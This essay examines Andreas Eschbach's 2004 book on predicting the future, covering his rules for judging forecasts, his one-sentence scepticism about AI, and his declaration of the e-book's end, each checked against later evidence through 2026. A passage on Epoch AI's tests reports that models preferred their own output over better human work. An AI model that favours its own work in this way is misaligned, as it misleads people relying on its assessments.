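# Andreas Eschbach's "Das Buch von der Zukunft" (2004) and its forecasts about technology

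## The book and its rules for judging predictions

*Das Buch von der Zukunft: Ein Reiseführer* ("The Book of the Future: A Travel Guide") is a 2004 nonfiction book by the German novelist Andreas Eschbach about how to research a realistic history of the coming decades and centuries. Rowohlt later issued it as *Das Buch der Zukunft*, with a copyright line of 2007. In 2021 Audio-To-Go released an unabridged audiobook under the original title, read by Peter Veit and just under eight hours long.

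Eschbach was born in Ulm in 1959. He studied aerospace engineering in Stuttgart and worked as a software developer before he became known as a novelist, mainly of science fiction. His first novel, *Die Haarteppichknüpfer* (1995), appeared in English as *The Carpet Makers*, and nine of his novels have won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, one of the main German awards in the genre.

The publisher's description of the audiobook *Das Buch von der Zukunft* (2021) consists mostly of questions about the world in fifty, a hundred or two hundred years: how people will live and in what kind of housing, whether nanorobots (microscopic machines) and human clones will be part of everyday life, what will happen once humanity has used up its oil, and whether people will emigrate into space if the climate tips. According to the description, the audiobook also explains how researchers arrive at their predictions and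 how easily they fool themselves. None of the questions is a forecast, if a forecast is a statement about the future definite enough to check later.

Rowohlt released pages 12 to 18 of the 2007 edition as a reading sample (the "publisher's sample"). The rules and examples below come from those pages, and their wording may differ from the 2004 printing.

### Predictions that deserve no belief

The sample chapter, "How not to predict the future", begins by criticizing yearbooks of prophecies, the brochures published annually under the name of Nostradamus or a lesser-known seer. Eschbach (2007) writes in *Das Buch der Zukunft* that he has great fun leafing through old ones in second-hand bookshops. Their writers predicted wars that never broke out and the assassination of rulers who are still alive or have since died peacefully. According to them, aliens should have landed long ago and several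 stable democracies should have become monarchies again. The seers regularly missed the events that did shake the world, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall and the attack on the World Trade Center.

Eschbach faults seers here for two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. He needs both, because a seer could avoid all misses by predicting everything, or all false alarms by predicting nothing. He calls their record devastating but gives no tally to support this.

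Eschbach observes that hardly any buyer of the brochures goes back at the end of the year, when the next issue is already in the shops, to count how many predictions came true. If many did, he thinks, sales would soon fall too low for the brochures to be profitable. He suspects that some people would rather have any prediction, even a preposterous one, than nothing to hold on to, and he finds that understandable in anyone whom the unknown frightens. The problem therefore lies partly with the readers, since many of the yearbook claims, such as that a king will return to his throne, can be checked.

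Eschbach gives "Sollog" as an example of cheating. Sollog, who also went by "Xineohpoel", was a self-appointed seer who drew attention on the internet for years with predictions that seemed startlingly accurate. He claimed to have foreseen the Oklahoma City bombing and Princess Diana's fatal accident, and regularly claimed the same of earthquakes. When he also claimed to have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, people looked into his record and, according to Eschbach, found two tricks. Sollog would write an impressive prediction after a notable event and backdate it by a few days or weeks. He also posted obscure texts in newsgroups (public discussion boards), and when something sensational happened he either reinterpreted one of them as a prediction or deleted it.

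The two tricks call for different defences, which Eschbach does not spell out. Backdating fails if someone other than the seer keeps the dated copy. This does not help with the newsgroup texts, which could carry a genuine date and still fit almost any disaster. To guard against such texts, the reader needs statements clear enough to be proved wrong. The reader also needs the complete set, because a person who posts a hundred riddles and deletes the ninety-nine that failed will look like a prophet.

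Eschbach then turns to predictions about times that nobody now living will see, and takes his example from science. Astrophysicists expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in a few billion years and boil away the oceans. They expect the Milky Way to run out of material for new stars in about 100 billion years, and every galaxy to have done so in 100,000 billion years. Black holes will then swallow the remaining matter and finally radiate away. Eschbach objects that this is only a theory, that no one can prove it, and that by the time it matters no one will remember who said it. He adds that the experts disagree. Some expect the universe to collapse again in about 100 billion years, and others posit a universe with no beginning and no end.

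This is the weakest of his rules, because it confuses whether anyone will be around to see the outcome with whether anyone has good evidence now. Astronomers cannot wait for the Sun to become a red giant, but they can test the theory on many other stars of different ages and masses, including some that are already red giants. A yearbook has no comparable evidence behind it. The disagreement among cosmologists is a better reason for doubt, but it concerns the fate of the universe and has almost no bearing on the Sun's.

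The rule is also awkward for Eschbach himself, who wants to write about the coming decades and "perhaps" the coming centuries. Hardly anyone who bought the book in 2004 will be alive in 2104 to check its predictions. If distance alone made a prediction worthless, much of his subject would be worthless too. A milder version of the rule still holds: a distant forecast is believable only on the basis of something people can test in the meantime.

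### Wishes, propaganda and the argument from motive

Eschbach writes that apparent predictions are very often wishes. When leading experts are asked about the future, they reliably reply that their own field is about to become important. Other predictions are propaganda by interested parties, who present a future as inevitable in the hope of bringing it about. He notes that some management seminars teach this openly, with the motto that the best way to predict the future is to create it.

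Eschbach's example is Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer behind the Saturn V that carried the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Excited by Apollo's success, von Braun predicted that people would land on Mars by 1985. Eschbach has no doubt that this was a personal wish rather than a realistic expectation. He judges similarly the researchers who promise intelligent machines and the people who expected the e-book to put an end to printed books.

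Von Braun's forecast has real merits. It names an event and a latest date, he put his name to it, and anyone could check it in 1985, when it proved wrong. It is among the easiest predictions in the chapter to score. The yearbook buyers never scored the predictions they had bought. Eschbach objects to the forecast's source. He argues from motive, discounting a forecast because the person making it gains if others believe it.

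The objection "he would say that anyway" can justify disregarding a forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a Mars landing by 1985 a 20 percent chance, and an engineer who wants money for the rocket then announces that it will happen. If the engineer would announce this with a probability of 90 percent whether or not the landing was on course, the announcement carries no information and the chance stays at 20 percent. If the engineer has some scruples, and the probability is still 90 percent when the landing is on course but only 45 percent when it is not, the announcement doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2 and the chance rises to about 33 percent. The chance does not fall below 20 percent in either case, so concluding that the landing will not happen requires separate reasons, about budgets, engines or radiation for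 example.

The people with the strongest motive to talk up a technology are often the ones who know most about it, so a reader who dismissed every source with a stake in it would have few informed ones left. Eschbach gives no advice on this in the chapter. He also writes "without doubt" about von Braun's state of mind, which is more certainty than he grants the astrophysicists.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

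Propaganda about the future can only work if beliefs have effects. Eschbach turns next to the self-fulfilling forecast, which comes true because people believe it and act on it. He introduces it with a joke in which a girl tells her friend that she would have stayed with her boyfriend, but she could no longer bear his moaning that he could see she would leave him one day.

Eschbach's economic example is the business cycle. If businesspeople believe a forecast of an upswing, they prepare for it by investing more, and the extra investment produces the upswing. Likewise, when a crisis is forecast, everyone buys only what is necessary and firms put off what investment they can, which sets off the slump or at least deepens it.

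The political example concerns the German rule that a party generally needs five percent of the vote to get its share of seats in parliament. If pollsters predict that a small party will miss this threshold, many of its supporters may switch to a larger party to avoid wasting their vote, and the small party fails because of the prediction. In an invented example, a party has the support of 5.4 percent of voters, enough to win seats, but a pollster forecasts that it will fall short. A tenth of its supporters then leave, and on election day it gets 5.4 × 0.9 = 4.86 percent and no seats.

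At 5.4 percent, the party can lose about 7.4 percent of its supporters before it falls below 5 percent. A party at 6 percent could lose a sixth of its supporters, and one at 10 percent could lose almost half. A forecast of this kind can therefore decide the outcome only near the threshold, where the pollster is also most likely to be wrong about the party's true support.

A forecast can also prevent the result it predicts. Suppose (still with invented numbers) that the small party has a larger ally with 30 percent, and that 2 percent of the ally's voters read the gloomy forecast and decide to help. They add 0.6 percentage points to the 4.86 percent who stayed, so the party reaches 5.46 percent and gets in. Whether the pollster's forecast comes true thus depends on which voters react to it. In the first story, anybody scoring the pollster on the result alone would count the forecast as a success,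 even though it was false on the day of publication.

Eschbach does discuss the opposite case, the self-defeating forecast, which fails because people believe it and act to prevent it. In his example, someone projects birth figures forward and warns that the education system will collapse. The authorities respond by building schools, enlarging universities, and training and hiring more teachers, and the system doesn't collapse. Eschbach asks whether the forecast was wrong or came just in time, or whether the authorities panicked and spent far too much, leaving too little money for other things. He remarks that such overspending also happens, but he doesn't answer the question.

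The warning contains two claims, one about how many children will need a school place and one about what will happen if nobody builds. Suppose a region has 100,000 school places and the forecaster expects 120,000 pupils. (These figures are also invented.) New schools can prevent the shortage, but they do not change the number of children already born. If 120,000 pupils enrol and all get a place, the forecaster was right about the number and the warning served its purpose. If the authorities built for 120,000 and only 105,000 enrol, the region has 15,000 places too many. A careful forecaster therefore states which claims depend on how people respond, so that later readers can judge the ones that do not.

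The cases also help explain why some propaganda succeeds and some does not. An economic upswing consists largely of investment and purchases, so if enough investors believe in one, they create much of it by investing. A Mars landing needs many years of government funding and machines that work, and belief could have helped only with the funding.

### Researching the future as for a novel

Eschbach says the book starts from imagining that he wants to write a history of the future that comes as close as possible to what will actually happen. He asks how he would have to research it, and which figures, dates and facts he would and would not rely on. In a novel he would tell only the story, but here he wants to show readers his research and his reasoning about how the story should go.

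Eschbach wants to identify where a writer still has room for invention and where the course of events already seems inevitable. He also looks for possible futures that depend on how cleverly individuals decide, and for points where conflicts are taking shape. For a novelist, these are openings for action, which he notes is enjoyable in a book but mostly unpleasant in life. First, though, he has to settle whether the story is worth telling at all, since so many prophets have announced the end of the world. He gives them a chapter of their own because there are so many.

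Eschbach shows his research, which is an advantage over the predictions he rejects. If a forecast based on a birth rate turns out wrong, for example, readers can check whether the birth rate or the reasoning was at fault. Sollog's public could not do this because he did not show any research.

Turned around, Eschbach's rules make a decent checklist for forecasters. A forecaster should say something definite, date it within a lifetime, leave a copy with someone else, have no stake in the matter and allow for the reactions of those who hear it. But a forecast can meet all these conditions and still be terrible. Suppose a disinterested person predicts that the temperature in Berlin will be exactly 31 degrees at noon on a particular New Year's Day ten years from now, and deposits the prediction with a notary. It breaks none of the rules, but there is no reason to believe it. The rules help to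 reject bad predictions, though the one about distance also excludes some good ones. They don't cover what makes an expectation well founded, such as how often similar things have happened before or how far a trend can run before something stops it. Eschbach raises the matter when he asks which figures to trust, but he doesn't answer the question in the publisher's sample.

The sample also contains no dates or probabilities of Eschbach's own. Its dates come from von Braun and the astrophysicists. His division between what is open and what looks inevitable is a useful start, but it has only two grades, and "inevitable" leaves no room for error. A forecaster who gives each of fifty developments an 80 percent probability can later check whether about forty came true, while one who sorts them into open and inevitable can check only the inevitable ones.

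Listeners to the whole book disagree about how well it has held up. One comment on the 2021 audiobook on the reading service Skoobe credits Eschbach with incredible foresight, says that pretty much everything he predicted has come true, and calls him the Nostradamus of the present. A reviewer of the same recording on Audible found the treatment superficial and the science at least ten years out of date. Neither names a specific prediction, so their verdicts don't count for much by Eschbach's own standard.

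### What a novelist can add

Studies of what science fiction writers contribute to futures research support his approach more than the listeners do. In *Science-Fiction-Futurologien*, Grillmayr (2026), a literary scholar at the University of Arts Linz, describes a shift in how people regard the genre. From 2017 on, she kept noticing American headlines such as "Nike and Boeing Are Paying Sci-Fi Writers to Predict Their Futures". Companies, universities and other organisations were consulting authors to think through possible futures or inform their strategy. Such links go back at least to the Cold War. Similar projects have also multiplied in German-speaking countries, where science fiction was considered trivial for even longer than in the English-speaking world.

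Grillmayr compares the science fiction story with the scenario, a short, sober description of a possible situation that planners and futures researchers write. Scenarios are always written in sets and get their meaning from comparison with one another. People often judge them by how probable, possible or plausible they are. A story is a single work of art, and part of its appeal is that it unsettles those categories. Grillmayr also shows that the two overlap, since science fiction readers argue constantly about scientific accuracy, and futures researchers invent individual characters and plots to notice developments they had overlooked. She finds that most scenarios rest less on calculated probabilities than on speculation that forces people to consider the unlikely.

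Eschbach wants to tell one history, as a novelist would, and also to show where it could branch, as a scenario writer would. The branching is the sounder part of his plan, because a single detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole. Suppose a story of the future depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Each detail that makes the story more vivid also makes it less likely to be true as a whole, but readers tend to feel that it makes the story more likely.

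German institutions have used writers in various ways. Grillmayr mentions *Future Work* (2021), an anthology from a project with federal research funding, in which authors wrote short stories based on scenarios by experts from several disciplines. According to a press release, Presseportal's *2070 wird … "noch viel verrückter, als wir es uns ausmalen können"*, the authors Karlheinz and Angela Steinmüller, Theresa Hannig and Bernd Flessner developed scenarios together and presented them to the public. In one, set in 2070, a former climate migrant called Lisa-Ida arrives in a society that optimises people in vitro and suffers an enormous culture shock, although social media had prepared her for it. A character can show this kind of reaction, which a table of birth rates and gene technologies would probably have left out. Fraunhofer INT's *Der Datenführer durch die Galaxie* (2023), a newsletter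 from a German research institute that analyses technological trends, reports on a three-day workshop in Hannover about using science fiction in futures research. It describes futures research as probably the only science with its own literary genre.

All of this is evidence that professionals find stories useful for widening the range of futures they consider, but not that novelists forecast well, since none of these projects tracked whether forecasts came true. Fiction is also said to be useful for shaping the future. The title of an essay by Karlheinz Steinmüller, included in the volume on foresight by Hauss, Ulrich and colleagues (2010), describes science fiction as a source of guiding images for innovation. If engineers take their aims from stories, then a story can be self-fulfilling, as the announcement of an upswing can. Eschbach also writes that the stories people tell about the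 future can influence it considerably.

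## What it said about artificial intelligence, and what happened next

Artificial intelligence appears in one sentence of the publisher's sample, between von Braun's Mars landing and the e-book. Eschbach writes that advocates of AI have been announcing for decades that the "intelligent computer", a machine "cleverer than humans", is about to arrive. He adds that this forecast "undoubtedly" serves to bring in more research money.

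He names no forecaster and gives no date. He doesn't call such a machine impossible, though his quotation marks around "artificial intelligence" suggest that he thought little of it. He therefore made no forecast about AI here that later events could refute. The sentence does imply that earlier announcements had come to nothing and that researchers made them for the money, and people can check both claims. Because it appears in a chapter on how not to predict the future, it also implies that readers should give such announcements little weight.

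Eschbach is harder on AI researchers than on von Braun. He attributes von Braun's Mars forecast to a personal wish, which can be sincere. He treats the AI researchers' forecasts as serving a purpose, in which case the researchers may not have believed them. This is a more serious accusation and needs more evidence.

### What the forecasters had promised

Several advocates did give dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Brödner (2001) quotes these forecasts in *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens*, a review of newer books on AI, and remarks that, unfortunately, none of them came true.

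Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

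Two of the books Brödner reviewed came out in German in 1999. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, wrote that year that humans would cease to be the most intelligent beings on Earth before the end of the 21st century. He also expected ordinary computer processors to surpass the brain in "complexity" around 2020, which Brödner takes to mean that they would have more switching elements than the brain has neurons, roughly 100 billion. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected a new generation of all-purpose robots every ten years, from the level of a lizard in 2010 to the human level in 2040.

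| Forecast | Due | In 2004 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1968 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Came true 29 years late |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1968 | Missed | Came true decades late |
| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1968 | Missed | Still not true |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed | Still not true |
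| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed | Still not true by his definition |
| Vinge: means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Not yet due | Doubtful for 2023; outer date of 2030 still open |
| Kurzweil: processors surpass the brain's neuron count | About 2020 | Not yet due | Came true about two years late |
| Kurzweil: humans no longer the most intelligent | 2100 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
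| Moravec: lizard-level robots | 2010 | Not yet due | Missed |
| Moravec: human-level robots | 2040 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Some of these scores are debatable. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match but never held the world title. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, so the second forecast came true either then or much later, depending on whether that proof counts as important. Good called his forecast "more probable than not", and a single miss can't refute a probability.

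Kurzweil's hardware forecast came close because the number of elements on a chip kept doubling at about the rate Brödner gives, once every 24 months or so. Intel's Pentium III of late 1999 had roughly 28 million transistors. At that rate, 10.5 doublings would bring the number to about 41 billion in 2020, and it would reach 100 billion around 2023. Apple's M1 Ultra had 114 billion in 2022. Comparing transistors with neurons doesn't mean much, though, since a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor only a few.

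The older forecasts fit Eschbach's description of advocates announcing that human-level machines are just about to arrive, but the newer ones do not, since a forecast made in 1999 put human-level robots in 2040. When his book came out, the best-known advocates were predicting machines decades away, and he could not yet have judged whether those forecasts were right.

By 2004, every forecast of a machine with general human abilities whose date had passed had failed. This was inevitable because no such machine existed yet, and it would have been true whether one was built in 2005 or never. In 1902, the year before the Wright brothers first flew, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed had also failed.

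The failures are still some evidence, because a long wait makes a quick arrival less likely. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude measure of this. After *n* years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI research got its name in 1956, so a reader in 2004 who knew nothing else could set *n* at 48. The chance is then 1/50, or 2 percent, for the following year and 22/71, or about 31 percent, for the 22 years to 2026. By this estimate, Eschbach was right to doubt anyone who predicted the machine for the next year, but he had much less reason to doubt that it would come within a generation.

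Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the pattern systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Such a date is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will come back to check. The finding supports a milder version of Eschbach's complaint, in which human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away.

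### A German sceptic and his own record

Eschbach's doubts were not unusual in Germany. Brödner, who worked at the Institut Arbeit und Technik in Gelsenkirchen, called Kurzweil and Moravec evangelists and complained that the promises made for AI were always the same and only the underlying technology changed. He described Moravec's later chapters as miserable science fiction passed off as science, and added that proper science fiction offers far more plausible ideas about where technology might go.

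Unlike Eschbach, Brödner gave technical reasons. Programs that manipulate symbols by formal rules do well on clearly structured problems, such as chess or mathematical proof, and badly on common sense and natural language. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are good at recognising patterns, but he wrote that they fail to process compound symbolic expressions logically. Kurzweil wanted to combine search through decision trees, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, but did not explain how they could fit together. Brödner had no doubt that chips would keep getting faster, but denied that speed alone would bring any more intelligence.

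Some of Eschbach's reasons have held up better than others. He was right that hardware alone does not think. But in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players by combining two of Kurzweil's ingredients, neural networks and tree search. The language models of 2026 are also neural networks, and they write long formal proofs, the kind of symbolic work Eschbach thought neural networks could not do. He also listed a telephone that interprets simultaneously among Kurzweil's unproven claims, but phones that translate calls live have been on sale since 2024.

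Brödner's overall verdict was that the visions would have no prospect of being realised "for a long time yet", but he didn't say how long. Without a date, his forecast is as hard to check as those of the seers in Eschbach's second-hand yearbooks. The same is true of Eschbach's own sentence about AI.

One of Brödner's objections remains open. He asked how the brain gives meaning to its patterns of activity and how it produces consciousness, and he doubted that a machine that turns speech into text understands the sentences. No proof or benchmark settles whether it does. People can test whether the machine is clever by giving it hard problems, but that is a separate question.

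### Were the forecasts made for money?

The best evidence for Eschbach's second claim would be private papers in which researchers gave later dates than in their grant applications. Weaker evidence would be that people who depend on AI funding predict earlier dates than people who do not, and that their dates move closer whenever money runs short. Eschbach offers neither in the passage.

His explanation fits several of the forecasters badly. Good and Vinge did not run AI laboratories whose budgets depended on the date. It fits Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worst. The books of Kurzweil and Moravec alarmed Joy. He accepted their visions and in 2000 called on researchers to give up technologies that are too dangerous, including robotics. Brödner thought this was a panic reaction, but such an appeal would not help to raise research money.

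Bold promises can also lead to funding cuts and damaged reputations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI research had fallen far short of its advocates' promises, and Britain cut its support. *Das große Staffelfinale* (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021) describes a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that investigated, among other things, the motives of people who talk about conscious AI. According to the project's description, scientists who take up machine consciousness risk damaging their reputations, while AI research and marketing add to the mystique by saying that a robot "thinks" or "feels".

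On the project's podcast, people who would gain from announcing conscious machines make very different claims. One episode, with the roboticist Junichi Takeno, is titled "Robots will soon have a consciousness", the kind of announcement Eschbach had in mind. Ralf Otte, a professor of AI in Ulm, has worked for some years towards putting consciousness on machines and would gain from the same announcement. But he told a group of school pupils that engineers can reproduce thinking and learning very well but cannot reproduce consciousness at all.

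Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts in their collection made much the same predictions, which at first seemed to count against the money theory. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' analysis found that researchers working on general, humanlike AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and that people outside the field expected it later still. Eschbach would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if everybody were honest, because people who think humanlike AI is near are more likely to spend their careers on it.

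Brödner looked at the same forecasters and never mentioned research money. He saw something like religious faith in them and a hunger for attention in the newspapers that printed their forecasts. The two critics agree that the forecasts are worthless but disagree about why anyone made them, and neither has evidence of the forecasters' motives. Some researchers surely exaggerated to get funding, but "undoubtedly" is too strong for the field as a whole. A forecast made to get funding can still be correct, as with von Braun.

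### Discounting interested parties in 2026

By 2026 far more money was at stake than research grants. Anthropic, a leading AI company, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research is attractive to investors. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing US regulators require before such a sale, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and expressly not on what it had observed from current ones. The claim is partly a forecast by a company with much to gain, and under Eschbach's rule, readers should discount it.

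METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The assessment has a large gap because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

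METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. A reader who assumed that the company always exaggerates would have corrected that report in the wrong direction. Acceleration impresses investors but also worries regulators and the public. Anthropic therefore has reasons both to overstate it and to understate it, so its motives are a poor guide to how its reports might be wrong.

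Google DeepMind had just as much reason to impress but reported the opposite. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In November, The News International reported an interview in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Google's stake in the matter does not show which is right.

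Knowing who gains is more useful for deciding which statements to check than which to believe. A reader can learn more about the pace of research at Anthropic from METR's assessment, even with its redactions, than from thinking about the share sale.

### "Cleverer than humans"

Whether Eschbach's machine now exists depends on which humans it has to beat, and at what. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticised the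 lack of proper credit for the earlier human work behind the proof. The AI relied on that work, but it did something that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to do.

In the same month the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when graded by hand against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

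A proof has a fixed goal and a computer can check every step, whereas a research report has no such check and its author has to judge what is worth saying. Machines have clearly met Simon and Newell's 1958 standard in mathematics. They have not met Good's 1965 standard, which requires a machine to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, because they fall short of a research group's ordinary staff. "Cleverer than humans" can refer to either standard, so forecasters who don't specify one can switch between them if their forecast fails.

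The advocates whom Eschbach mocked were therefore wrong about the timing, but much less wrong about where the technology was heading. Eschbach did not write that little would come of AI, and a reader in 2004 who drew that conclusion from his sentence would have been seriously mistaken. But nothing in the passage indicates how far AI would advance within 22 years.

### Eschbach on AI since 2004

Eschbach has returned to the subject in fiction. Frick (2020), in *Wie künstlich ist Intelligenz?*, collected science fiction stories by nine writers, including Eschbach and Frick himself. Reinhard Karger wrote the afterword. He is from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the kind of institution Eschbach's remark about research money was aimed at.

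Eschbach was also a guest on the Karlsruhe podcast about conscious AI, in an episode titled "Most SF novels are meant as a warning, not as instructions". In the final episode, which Wendland and colleagues published on 16 November 2021, he joined from home in Brittany and answered school pupils' questions with philosophers, a theologian and Otte. Brödner had asked for this sort of debate twenty years earlier, with several disciplines taking part and the future of AI not left to computer experts.

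Neither appearance means that Eschbach changed his mind about AI's advocates. A novelist can warn about a clever machine without believing people who say it will arrive soon. The danger only has to be possible, and his 2004 sentence did not rule it out.

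## What it said about electronic books, networks and other technology

Eschbach writes that, a few years earlier, quite a few people had seriously expected the e-book to bring about the "end of the book". Instead, he says, "the end of the e-book" came, and the book trade reported record numbers of new titles.

The two-sentence passage on electronic books is much easier to check than the one on AI. It claims that the e-book had come to an end, that the printed book had not, and that publishers were bringing out more new titles than ever. The first claim describes the recent past, but the word "end" also makes it a forecast, because it implies that the e-book would not come back.

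### The end of the e-book

By 2004 there was good evidence for the claim. Two Californian start-ups, NuvoMedia and SoftBook Press, released the first well-known e-book readers in 1998. In March 2000 Stephen King published a novella, *Riding the Bullet*, only as an electronic file, and readers ordered about 400,000 copies in a day. Expectations rose accordingly. Andersen Consulting forecast that e-books would bring in 2.3 billion dollars in the United States in 2005, about a tenth of consumer spending on books. Dick Brass, who led Microsoft's work on e-books, predicted that by 2020 nine out of ten titles would sell in electronic form.

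Gemstar, known for on-screen television guides, bought both start-ups in 2000 and gave up the business in 2003. The bookseller Barnes & Noble stopped selling e-books the same year. In 2005 American trade publishers earned about 11 million dollars from e-books at wholesale prices. Even after allowing for the retailers' margin, Andersen's forecast was about a hundred times too high.

Eschbach was right to distrust such predictions, and considering the motives behind them would have helped a reader judge them. Microsoft wanted publishers to adopt its own e-book format, so Brass had good reason to make the change sound inevitable. But Eschbach also had a stake, since he made his living from printed novels. A reader who discounts Brass because of his employer has reason to be a little wary of Eschbach's claim that the e-book is dead.

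The declaration was premature. In April 2004 Sony began selling the Librié in Japan, the first e-reader with an electronic ink screen, which reflects light as paper does. Amazon launched the Kindle in the United States in November 2007, the year of the Rowohlt edition, and its first stock sold out in five and a half hours.

Germany followed slowly. Amazon opened a German Kindle shop in 2011, and several bookselling chains launched a rival device, the Tolino, in 2013. According to the Börsenverein, the German Publishers and Booksellers Association, e-books rose from 0.5 percent of turnover in the general book market in 2010 to 4.3 percent in 2014. At the same growth rate, their share would have reached about 37 percent in 2018.

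Instead, the e-book share of the market levelled off. According to the Börsenverein's *Wirtschaftspressekonferenz 2025* (2025), it was 5.0 percent in 2019 and 5.8 percent in 2020. In December 2019 Germany cut the value-added tax on e-books from 19 to 7 percent, the rate for printed books, and in the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed the bookshops. The figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase. The Börsenverein has since revised its sample, and its *Buchmarkt kompakt 2025/2026* (2026) puts the share at 6.0 percent for 2020 and 6.3 percent for 2025, a pace at which e-books would reach a tenth of the market in the late 2080s.

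The book wholesaler Libri reports that e-book revenue was stable in 2025, so e-books' market share rose slightly that year only because the rest of the market shrank.

### Readers and buyers

A survey by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, suggests that reading e-books is much more common. According to Bitkom's *Trend zum E-Book* (2025), 51 percent of Germans read e-books at least now and then, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and 23 percent read only or mainly e-books, up from 16 percent.

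These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of e-book buyers. The Börsenverein counted 3.4 million in 2025, or 4.5 percent of the population aged ten and over. If 23 percent of everyone over 16 read mainly e-books, there would be about 16 million such readers, nearly five for every buyer.

Part of the gap exists because the Börsenverein's share covers only e-books bought individually for at least 0.49 euros and excludes textbooks and reference works. It also doesn't count e-books borrowed from a public library's online service, read through a monthly subscription or downloaded as free classics. But this doesn't easily explain a jump of eleven percentage points in a year when revenue did not change. People also tend to overstate their reading in surveys, and some may count any long text they read on a phone. The true level of e-book reading probably lies between the two measures, both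 of which show that people still read e-books.

Rowohlt also appears to sell Eschbach's own book as an e-book. The ISBN in the file name of the publisher's sample begins with 978-3-644, as does the ISBN of a Rowohlt e-book listed by Kobo (2016).

### A bad device and a good idea

Eschbach saw a product fail and concluded that the idea behind it had failed. To draw that conclusion safely, he would have needed to know why people had not bought the product.

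NuvoMedia's Rocket eBook cost about 500 dollars at launch, weighed more than 600 grams and had a liquid-crystal screen like a laptop's. The catalogue was small, and owners had to download books to a computer and transfer them by cable. The first Kindle cost 399 dollars, weighed under 300 grams and had an electronic-ink screen. It could download a book over the mobile phone network in about a minute, and Amazon offered some 90,000 titles on the first day.

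Engineers and publishers could therefore remove most of the early obstacles. Screens and batteries were already improving for other reasons, and publishers could supply more titles once there were enough customers. It would have been much better evidence against the idea if readers had tried a light, cheap device with a good screen and a full catalogue and still refused it, but nobody could run that test in 2004.

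This criticism relies on hindsight. Eschbach's doubt was reasonable in 2004, when a sceptic could fairly have said that every failed product has admirers who blame the screen or the price, and that most failed products do not come back. But he was wrong to write "end" when the evidence showed only failure so far, and the book gives no reason why the obstacles should be permanent. The Librié went on sale in the year his book first appeared, so at least one large company thought they were not permanent.

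The enthusiasts made a similar mistake in the other direction. They assumed that e-books would completely replace printed books because they were a better way of delivering them. When that forecast failed, Eschbach concluded that nothing would remain of e-books. A forecaster who told a German audience in 2004 that e-books would take between 5 and 10 percent of the market within twenty years would have been right.

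### What happened to the printed book

Eschbach's second claim has held up. E-books have about 6 percent of the general market in Germany, whereas Brass expected them to make up 90 percent of titles by 2020. Excluding their online sales, bookshops took 3.93 billion euros in 2025, about 41 percent of the book trade's turnover.

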